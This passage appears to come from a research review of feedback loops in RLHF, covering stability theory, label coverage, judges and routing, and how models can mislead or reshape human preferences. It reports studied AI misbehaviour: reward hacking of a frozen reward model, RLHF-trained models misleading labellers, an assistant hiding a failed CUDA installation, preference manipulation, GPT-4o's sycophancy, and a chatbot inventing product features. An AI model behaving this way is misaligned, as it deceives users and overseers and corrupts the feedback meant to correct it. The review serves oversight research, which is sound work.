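Agents that take many steps are harder to stabilise. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, gives an environment in which, for every mixture of policies, some other policy would do substantially better. A weaker form, local stability, is always achievable. It weights possible improvements by how often the current policies reach each situation, so it can miss gains in situations they rarely reach. When a model gives single answers that don't affect later prompts, local and global stability are the same.

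The regularisation theorem for reinforcement learning covers such agents, but the λ it requires grows with the number of situations. For a model that writes one token at a time, every possible partial text is a separate situation, so the required λ is extremely large.

Many of the theorems also assume that the data depend only on the latest model. Reward loops break this assumption when developers keep old comparisons or continue training the same judge. But Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024) prove in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* that retraining still converges with enough regularisation if the influence of the past fades.

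The judge's sensitivity may also change as the policy drifts into regions where the reward model is less reliable, a problem that *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) tries to account for. If scores in those regions respond more sharply to retraining, an estimate of L made near the reference policy would be too low.

### Measuring feedback in a real loop

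To apply these results, developers need to know the strength of the feedback, which Hardt shows how to calculate from three successive models. In the padding loop, the first three values are 0, 1 and 1.8. The second step is 0.8 times the first, so the feedback is 0.8 and the end point is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. Two rounds of retraining are therefore enough to predict where the loop will settle. Developers of a real loop could track a policy's probabilities or a judge's scores on a fixed set of answers, though the prediction would be less exact because real feedback may not be linear.

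The calculation can give a wrong result if the prompts or labelling rules change during those rounds. Developers could reduce this problem by running two loops in parallel with the same prompts, anchors and training methods but different starting policies. A change that added the same amount to the padding in both loops would not affect the gap between them. Padding values of 0 and 2 would become 1 and 2.6 after a round, so the gap would shrink from 2 to 1.6. If the gap kept shrinking from many different starts, developers would have good evidence for a single end point.

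Developers could estimate L by training judges on answers from policies that differ by known amounts, then comparing the judges' scores on the same answers. They would need to test both large and small differences and look for the biggest change in any score, since an average could hide a sensitive region. An L safely below 2β would support the contraction argument.

People would still have to compare answers from the end point with answers from the reference policy and earlier rounds, without knowing which is which. In the padding loop, both parallel runs would settle at 5, and only the human comparisons would show that people wanted 0.

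## Whether labels reach the answers the model now gives

In the padding loop, human labels reduced the padding only because they applied to the policy's current answers. Developers could save money by reusing labels from before training or by having a judge label the current answers. Researchers disagree about how well either substitute works.

### What a label covers

A reward model has to extrapolate to answers unlike those people have compared. Coverage is how well the labelled answers represent the answers a policy gives. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measure it by the largest ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability in the data:

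C = max of policy(y) / data(y).

The reward model's average squared error on the policy's answers can't exceed C times its average squared error on the labelled ones, where C is the largest ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability in the labelled data. Suppose padded answers make up 1% of the labelled data, and the reward model overrates them by one point but scores everything else correctly. Its average squared error on the labelled data is 0.01. For a policy that pads 90% of the time, C is 90 and the average squared error on the policy's answers is 0.9.

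Song and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning can succeed with old labels if those labels cover every policy within a certain KL divergence of the reference. Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the policy directly on the old comparisons, needs labels that cover every possible policy. Reinforcement learning needs less coverage because the policy keeps generating answers during training, and developers can use those answers, even unlabelled, to measure and penalise its divergence from the reference.

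A KL penalty can therefore keep old labels useful for longer. If scores stay within a fixed range and people labelled answers from a fixed reference policy, the penalty limits likelihood ratios and so also limits C, however many rounds the loop runs. With a weak penalty, the limit on C is so high that the old labels guarantee almost nothing.

Old labels also limit what training can achieve. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) guarantees only that training on them will match policies that the data cover well. If the starting policy almost never writes the best answers, the labels may not show that those answers are best.

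In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue for labelling the current policy's answers. Each batch moves the policy closer to its target, so the next batch contains more of the answers the target policy would give. They show that, ignoring constants, reaching an error of ε takes at least C/ε² labels if all of them describe the starting policy's answers, where C is a related measure of coverage. Labelling the latest policy's answers in each round reduces this to C × ln(1/ε). For an error of 0.1, that is 2.3 × C labels instead of 100 × C.

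The proof assumes that labels follow the true preferences, so it doesn't cover a biased judge. Kim and colleagues also describe a way to choose a varied set of answers before training, and two rounds are then enough. Well-chosen early labels could replace many later ones, at least if developers know which features of an answer matter.

Developers can also adjust a reward model without collecting new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives more weight to old comparisons between answers that the current policy often produces. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model to the current policy's unlabelled answers, which sped up training and raised true reward in its tests. Neither method adds human judgments about kinds of answers that the old labels don't cover.

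### Judge labels against executed tests

In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) compared a judge's labels with true labels during reinforcement learning. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 400 steps on short Python exercises and ran each program's tests to get the gold reward.

Three of the four runs started with the same reward model, which estimates a program's quality from surface features of its code. The researchers had fitted it to test results for 1,600 programs by the untrained policy. In one run, they kept this reward model frozen. In two others, they refitted it every 25 steps on 10% of the policy's recent programs, using labels from a judge that didn't run the code in one run and test results in the other. The fourth run used test results as the reward for every program.

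| Reward during training | Final learned reward | Final gold reward | Highest gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Refitted on a judge's labels | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Refitted on test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Test results for every program | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

With the frozen reward model, the policy ended up writing fragments of about 17 tokens that scored well but rarely worked. Refitting the reward model on the judge's labels of current answers gave about two thirds of the improvement that refitting on test results did, even though the judge's labels were off by 0.32 on average.

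The experiment used one random seed, a deliberately weak reward model and no human labels. No run added the same number of test results for the starting policy's programs, so the new labels may have helped because they described current answers or because there were more of them. Gold reward fell by a third from its peak even when the policy was trained directly on it, so errors in the reward can't explain all of the decline in the other runs.

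Reddy and Karmakar hoped that the labels would also warn of a growing gap between learned and gold reward. At each refit, they measured the average size of the reward model's errors on the newly tested programs. They predicted that this drift measure would have a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with the gap. The correlation was 0.06, although refitting did reduce the gap.

One possible reason is that the measure ignores the direction of errors. A reward model that scores half the programs 0.3 too high and the rest 0.3 too low has an average error of 0.3 but no gap. Fifteen refits are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely. Still, a steady average error doesn't establish that the policy has stopped exploiting the reward.

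### Labelling current answers or random ones

In a separate test, Reddy and Karmakar asked which programs are worth labelling. They built a small artificial programming language with 80 tasks and fitted a simple reward model for each task. In one method, they labelled the programs that the reward model currently scored highest, refitted the model and repeated. This imitates on-policy labelling, because a policy is trained to produce high-scoring programs, but they did not train a policy. In another method, they labelled random programs.

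The test had each reward model choose the best of up to 4,096 new programs, then compared the gold reward of its choice with the highest available. On this measure, 300 labels on top-scoring programs beat 3,000 on random ones. With 3,000 labels, labelling top-scoring programs reached 0.664, against 0.579 for random labelling. Labelling the programs on which several reward models disagreed most reached 0.587. The labels seem to have helped most where the reward model's mistakes would affect its choice.

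The advantage of labeling top-scoring programs did not appear on real Python code, where one reward model had to score programs for hundreds of problems. Using 240 labels on top-scoring programs gave a result of 0.144, and using 720 labels on random programs gave 0.170, a difference well within chance. Increasing the number of labels on top-scoring programs to 720 raised the result only to 0.147.

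Reddy and Karmakar suspect the failure occurs because fitting the top-scoring programs corrects their scores but worsens the ranking of other programs, though they haven't tested this. A weak reward model doesn't explain the failure, because very weak ones had still benefited in the artificial language. Poor coverage doesn't seem to explain it either, since a mixture of top-scoring and random programs reached only 0.148.

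In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found a large advantage in labelling a language model's current answers rather than those of the starting policy. They trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, and a much larger reward model, fitted to real human feedback, supplied the labels. One method collected every comparison on the starting policy's answers. The others used the current policy's answers, either in blocks of about 25,600 comparisons or in batches of 64, and all of them did better.

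The best method generated 16 answers to each prompt and selected for labeling the pair on which an ensemble of 100 small networks disagreed most. For a question about the sentiment of a comment, it would select "positive" and "Neutral" rather than two answers that both meant "positive". With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched the result of using 200,000 comparisons of the starting policy's answers.

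The methods that updated after every batch also added a small constant to the training signal to prevent a collapse, so freshness wasn't the only difference. The simulated labeller also graded the final policies, so a policy that exploited the labeller's errors would have looked better as a result.

Choosing carefully which current answers to label may add little. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) labelled only current answers and compared random pairs with pairs picked by an active selection method. Across four models of up to 7 billion parameters, active selection brought little or no gain in win rate and made each training cycle about 20 times as long. It did help one small Gemma model avoid the collapses that occurred in some runs with random pairs.

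Their method picks prompts where the policy is uncertain, but then picks the pairs of answers that the policy already separates most clearly. Asghari and colleagues instead looked for disagreement about which answer was better, and this difference may explain their better results.

Labeling fresh answers didn't make up for a bad judge. When Oh and colleagues used a small model, DeBERTa, to supply the labels, policies won over 90% of comparisons judged by DeBERTa, but their accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than ten percentage points.

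### Repairing a reward with the reference policy

Labels on current answers can also miss a fault that all those answers share, such as padding. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, avoid this by comparing the current policy's behaviour with a reference policy's. They start from a hand-written reward and learn a correction to add to it. When the original reward ranks a pair wrongly, they favour lowering the score of the worse behaviour over raising the score of the better one, because they assume that most exploits come from behaviour that the reward overrates.

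They tested this on four simulated tasks. In one, the hand-written reward was the average speed of traffic on a motorway, and self-driving cars raised it by blocking the on-ramp so that other cars couldn't join. On all four tasks, the method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch and asking about behaviour on which several reward models disagreed. Some alternatives repaired the same hand-written reward. Even with the new correction rule, these were less efficient than the method on every task except traffic, so the choice of comparisons mattered. The preferences were simulated, and each result averages only three seeds.

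Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that once the policy stops changing, its true reward is at least as high as the reference policy's. Suppose the policy always does A and the reference always does B. People have compared the two, and if they preferred B, the repaired reward must score B higher. A policy that maximises this reward wouldn't choose A, so the policy would change in the next round.

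Unlike the convergence theorems, this result connects a fixed point to what people want. But the proof needs error-free preferences, a label for every pair of behaviours that the two policies can produce, a reward that fits all the labels, and a policy that fully maximises that reward. The repair may also fail for behaviour that nobody has compared. In a simulation of insulin dosing, the policy eventually got worse when training on the repaired reward ran longer than it had during the repair.

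### Sending hard cases to people

If a judge labels most comparisons correctly, developers could reserve human labels for the rest. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label every pair of answers and trained a reward model on the labels. GPT-4o's labels were wrong more often where the reward model disagreed with them or gave the two answers nearly equal scores. The procedure sends some of those pairs to people to label, retrains the reward model and repeats.

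On HH-RLHF, a set of conversation pairs that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% when humans labeled 6% of the pairs. A policy trained on the resulting data beat its starting model 58.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% with GPT-4o's labels alone and 52.5% when the same number of human labels went to random pairs. A version that started from a smaller judge and used no human labels stayed near 75% accuracy through five rounds.

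The targeted labels did better than using human labels for every pair, which gave 55.7%. But Xu and colleagues had altered those human labels by training a reward model on the original choices and reversing the 25% that conflicted with its predictions, which they treated as mistakes. This probably favours a method that also uses a reward model to find mistakes.

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large a judge's error is, because the judge's confidence is not a reliable guide to whether it is right. Suppose the judge gives answer A a 90% chance of winning, but three other models put the chance at 40% on average. The judge's expected squared error is 0.4 × 0.1² + 0.6 × 0.9², or 0.49. If all four models put the chance at 50%, the expected squared error is 0.25, so the disputed pair goes to people first. The method can also favour people whose preferences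 the judge predicts badly.

When 20% of comparisons had true labels and the rest had AI labels, the trained policies recovered 75% to 86% of the gap between training on only AI labels and training on only true ones. The preferences were synthetic. Like Xu and colleagues, Ding and colleagues used a fixed set of answers, so neither experiment tested routing inside an adaptive loop.

Inside a loop, the policy might learn to pad its answers while the judge's confidence that padded answers are better rises to 95%. If people see only the low-confidence judgments, they would check none of these. Checking with other models helps only if they don't share the judge's preference for padding. As a partial safeguard, Xu and colleagues have people check a small sample of the labels that look safest.

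Routing also assumes that people do better on the hard cases, which may not be true for questions with right answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), routing by confidence improved on the AI's accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points across 952 questions. On 122 questions where the AI had low confidence, it was right 37.7% of the time, and people who were shown its top two answers were right 38.3% of the time. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a router that sends questions to people only when they match narrow patterns on which laypeople clearly do better. Routing suits preferences better, because people's own choices set the standard.

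Developers can also use a judge's score as evidence without treating it as a label. Reddy and Karmakar trained a small model to predict test results from the judge's score and features of the code, which cut the average error from 0.35 to 0.15. Showing the judge its past mistakes raised the error to 0.40. Rescaling the judge's scores to match test results improved their average accuracy but increased the average overestimate on the most overrated programs from 0.52 to 0.76. Rescaling also can't change which program the judge ranks first.

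### An experiment with human labels

None of these experiments compared human labels with labels from another source while also varying which answers were labeled. A better test would have four groups of runs, all starting from the same policy. Two groups would use human labels and two would use a judge's. In each pair, one group would use labels on the starting policy's answers, and the other would use labels on a random sample of the current policy's answers. Every run would receive the same number of labels, retrain its reward model on the same schedule and keep all its earlier labels. People who hadn't supplied training labels would then compare the final answers without knowing which group each answer came from.

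Repeating the test with a strong and a weak KL penalty would show whether coverage is the explanation. If it is, human labels on the starting policy's answers should do almost as well as labels on the current policy's answers under the strong penalty and fall behind under the weak one.

With 5,000 labels per run and four seeds, the experiment would need about 60,000 human labels, because runs with different penalties could share the labels on the starting policy's answers. A large laboratory could collect that many, since HH-RLHF has 161,000 training comparisons. If people preferred one group's final answers 55% of the time, about 800 comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting that preference, though large differences between seeds would require more runs.

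Developers would learn most from comparing a judge's labels on current answers with human labels on old ones. In the programming experiment, the run with the judge did better, but it also had more labels, and the old labels were test results rather than human labels.

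## Whether human judgments can be misled or changed by the model

Human labels on the policy's current answers anchor a loop only if they reflect what people want. Training can weaken that link because it rewards whatever makes people, or a reward model fitted to their choices, prefer the policy's answers. Labellers may miss a visible error or see only part of what the policy did. The policy may also change what people want over time, and then even sincere, well-informed labels can lead the loop away from what they originally wanted.

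### Answers that convince without being correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran the best-known experiment on missed errors. They used small open models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program for a difficult problem. People then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and ten minutes to judge each program.

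For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one fitted to human verdicts on similar arguments and the other to general chatbot preferences. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. The table compares people's judgments before and after training.

| Training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
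|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. People used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so laziness doesn't explain their extra mistakes. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the judges' own tests. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness instead, the wrong outputs misled people far less often, so the flawed reward seems to have caused the extra mistakes.

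In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems in the training code. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's assessment, this made 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. The code didn't give the reward models the passages at all. On most questions, a policy trained this way can learn to give convincing answers but not correct ones.

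They repeated one of the question experiments with full passages, a newer model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original run had shown no gain. When they cut the passages short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. The code had also cut short about 30% of that model's problem descriptions.

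In a reply included in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues say that such cuts are common in training software. They add that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. That fairly describes their own judges, who had three minutes for a passage that takes perhaps 15 to read. But it supports a narrower claim than their paper's title makes. If the grader can't check an answer, training rewards arguments that sound right, and people in a hurry then believe them. The experiment doesn't show that this happens when the policy and the grader both have the information they need.

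Later work supports the narrower claim. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. In a simulated marketplace, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language the researchers measured, including empty rhetoric and statements that are true but deceptive. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that rewarding a model only for changing people's beliefs substantially increased misaligned tactics, because the reward didn't distinguish honest from dishonest persuasion. Combining guidance on strategy, a better starting model and a reward that accounted for tactics made the model better behaved and more persuasive, so misleading people isn't always the most effective way to earn their approval.

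### When labellers see only part of what happened

More time would have helped someone with the passage in hand, but it doesn't help a labeller who never receives the relevant facts. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this case mathematically. Their labeller sees a record of the agent's work, such as a log, and forms a belief about which events could have produced it. The labeller then values the record at the average true value of those events, weighted by that belief. Even with unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF learns these apparent values instead of the true ones. For any policy,

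apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate.

If training finds a policy that looks better than the truly best one but is worse, people must either overestimate the trained policy more or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call the first result deceptive inflation. They call the second overjustification, in which the policy gives up true value to make a good impression. They prove that at least one must occur whenever the policy that looks best isn't the best, provided that the same events always produce the same record.

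*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) applies the result to agents whose full records people don't have time to check. A worse policy can look best only if evaluation errors favour it by more than its shortfall in true value.

In the main example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. The drivers are worth 1 point and CUDA another 10. A failed CUDA installation costs 5 points, and hiding the error message costs 1 more. A visible failure is therefore worth −4 in total, and a hidden one −5. After a hidden failure, the log shows only that the drivers installed correctly. The log would look the same if the assistant had stopped after installing the drivers, an outcome worth 1 point. A user who thinks the two explanations equally likely values this log at −2, and so rates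 a hidden failure 2 points higher than a visible one.

A third choice is to report the error and try to fix it. If the fix works 10% of the time, this choice has an expected value of 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5.

| After a failed installation | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Try to fix it openly | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Report it and stop | −4 | −4 |
| Hide it | −5 | −2 |

Fixing the error is the best choice and hiding it is the worst, but RLHF would teach the assistant to hide it. People would repeat their mistake in every new round of labeling as long as they read the same incomplete log.

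Without the option of a fix, RLHF no longer favors hiding failures once users think such a log is more than 83% likely to conceal one. But suspicion can also lead the assistant to a worse choice. Suppose that users are 90% sure of a hidden failure and CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time. The assistant should install the drivers and stop, for 1 point, but users would value that log at −4.4. Openly attempting the CUDA installation is worth −2.5, and users value it correctly, so RLHF trains the assistant to make an attempt that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding anything.

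Lang and colleagues show that the gap disappears if labellers know exactly how the policy behaves and reason perfectly about it. Audits of the full logs could bring labellers closer to this. Another fix is to build the labeller's beliefs into the reward model. In four small tests, ordinary RLHF always chose a wrong policy, while the corrected version chose the right one three times, though the researchers think one of those was luck.

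The correction can't recover information that the labels don't contain. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, so developers can't tell from people's choices which they would prefer. The correction also requires developers to know what each labeller believes, and those beliefs may differ. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops a more general theory of such beliefs and the ambiguity they leave.

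### When the model changes what people want

In both of these problems, there is a true value that labellers can get wrong. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) do not assume such a value in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their framework, a person's outlook can change, including through the AI system's actions, and each outlook has its own reward function.

In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if a system shows him one anyway, he becomes a believer and wants more. The first scores −100 points by his original outlook, and each later one scores +100 by his new outlook. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead.

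Bob's original preferences favour never showing him such material, even if he becomes a believer, while his new preferences favour always showing it, even if he stops believing. No policy is best under both sets of preferences, a situation Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity. Satisfying "the preferences Bob has" is therefore not a single target, because the policy helps determine which preferences he has.

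They compare eight ways to choose a target and find faults in all of them. Judging by Bob's final outlook gives the system a reason to convert him, even if it takes only one step. Judging by his initial outlook protects him if he starts as a sceptic. But if he starts as a believer, the system will try to keep him one, even after he has changed his mind.

A system that serves a person's initial outlook can also lead them into a life they dislike. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate living as one. A system that served this initial ambition would push him into that life and keep him there. A more cautious rule allows only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing under every possible outlook. In Bob's case, the only policy this rule allows is doing nothing.

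We can't tell from the mathematics which influence is legitimate. The same numbers could describe a student who dislikes a subject until a tutor makes it interesting, and few people would object to the tutor's influence.

In an adaptive loop, new human comparisons reflect people's latest preferences, so retraining may not undo the change. Once Bob is a believer, he will sincerely ask for more. Older labels preserve his earlier view, including any part he had good reason to abandon. These examples are constructed, as is the model in which users' tastes drift towards a generator's output, so they don't show how much real systems change people. A paid labeller who reads a few answers is probably harder to change than someone who talks to a chatbot every day.

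A label can change without any deep change in the person. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often have no settled opinion and construct one from cues in the question. After removing highly inconsistent annotators from existing data, the researchers found that the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The policy's wording is one of the cues, so training could exploit it.

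Developers could measure a model's lasting influence by randomly giving some people access to it and comparing their later preferences with those of people who didn't have access. This would show whether the model had changed people's preferences, but people would still have to decide whether the change was welcome.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Human feedback can make a widely used model worse, as an update to GPT-4o showed. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a version that was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

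According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers.

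OpenAI gives no figures for the weights, but a hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and user ratings score the flattering one 2 points higher. If user ratings have 25% of the total weight, the candid answer scores 0.25 points higher overall. If they have 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher, although neither signal has changed.

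Before OpenAI released the update, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't name sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The other evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. It now says it will block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

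In an earlier statement, reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The episode is good evidence that people's momentary approval can differ from what they or the developer want in the longer term. It isn't evidence that the model changed anyone's lasting preferences, because OpenAI withdrew it within days and didn't report measuring such changes. Human judgment also provided the warning, but it came from a few testers, and OpenAI gave more weight to a larger amount of favourable data.

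### Ways to get better judgments

Defenders of human labels can plausibly reply that these failures come from hurried, poorly informed people, and that developers can give them more time, expertise or help. But the evidence that extra deliberation helps is weak so far. In the most relevant test, from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people read arguments about an unfamiliar scientific topic, then discussed them in small groups for three to ten minutes. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. The discussion gave people no new evidence, so more time to check facts could still help.

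The case for using expert judges also hasn't been tested directly. OpenAI's testers noticed something that didn't show up in ordinary users' ratings. But Wen and colleagues had experienced Python programmers judge programs, and 90% of them made more mistakes after the model was trained. Greater expertise might have protected them, but the experiment didn't compare levels of expertise.

There is better evidence that AI can help people judge. In a debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Carro and colleagues used two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and recruited people so that roughly half began with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Combining several people's votes after a debate,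 weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

These improvements still leave many wrong labels. The 57.6% figure comes from about 90 people, so it has a margin of error of about 10 points, and that range includes the 50% expected from guessing. Developers also cannot assume that AI judges benefit in the same way. Without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop could be due to chance.

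Developers could keep only the labels that people feel sure about. Across the debate experiments, this raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0% but discarded over 70% of the labels. However, Wen and colleagues found that training the model made people more confident in wrong answers, so a filter that works on an untrained model's arguments could fail once a policy has learned what makes people confident.

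The debaters in this experiment hadn't trained against their judges either. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, another 2026 paper, addresses that gap. Carro and colleagues describe it as the first evidence that debate training reduces exploitation compared with ordinary AI feedback. They also cite work in which debaters trained with a weaker AI judge became more accurate at mathematics but learned to exploit the judge.

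Other methods give the judge an easier question. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), AI advisers work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a judge can verify. This improved judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often a person carries out the check incorrectly. If these rates are 20% and 10%, a false claim survives one check at most 30% of the time and five independent checks at most about 0.2% of the time. But a trained policy might learn which false claims pass, and then the checks would no longer be independent.

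Delaying ratings until the outcome is known has the strongest evidence in a task close to ordinary use. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a shopping chatbot that knows product features that the customer doesn't. Training on immediate ratings taught the chatbot to claim that televisions had features they lacked. *RLHS* instead uses a language model to simulate what happens after the purchase, and the evaluator gives a rating only after seeing the outcome. A false claim may still win the sale, but it doesn't improve the television the customer receives.

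The training labels came from a language model playing the customer, but 200 people then tried the finished chatbots.

| Training feedback | Rating before the outcome (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | True value (−1 to 1) | Regretted the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The ratings given before the outcome were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. Liang and colleagues caution that a simple simulation may not capture outcomes that depend on many later steps. The method also requires people's preferences to stay the same. A rating given after the event is close to judging by the person's final outlook. That standard gave Bob's system the most freedom to convert him, since he would also be satisfied afterwards.

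This evidence does not yet show that human labels stay reliable when the policy knows much more than its judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four kinds of oversight game, in which debate did best but all four succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

A convincing test would use problems that judges can't solve alone but whose answers the experimenters know, such as programming problems with hidden tests. The policy and the reward model would both receive the full problem, to avoid the fault that Chandna and colleagues found. Researchers would train the policy on the assisted labels for several rounds, then measure how often the judges accepted its wrong answers. With about 360 wrong answers from before training and 360 from after, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 30% to 40%. They would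 then repeat this with stronger policies and the same judges. If acceptance of wrong answers stayed low as the gap in ability widened, developers would have good reason to trust the labels even on problems the judges couldn't solve alone.
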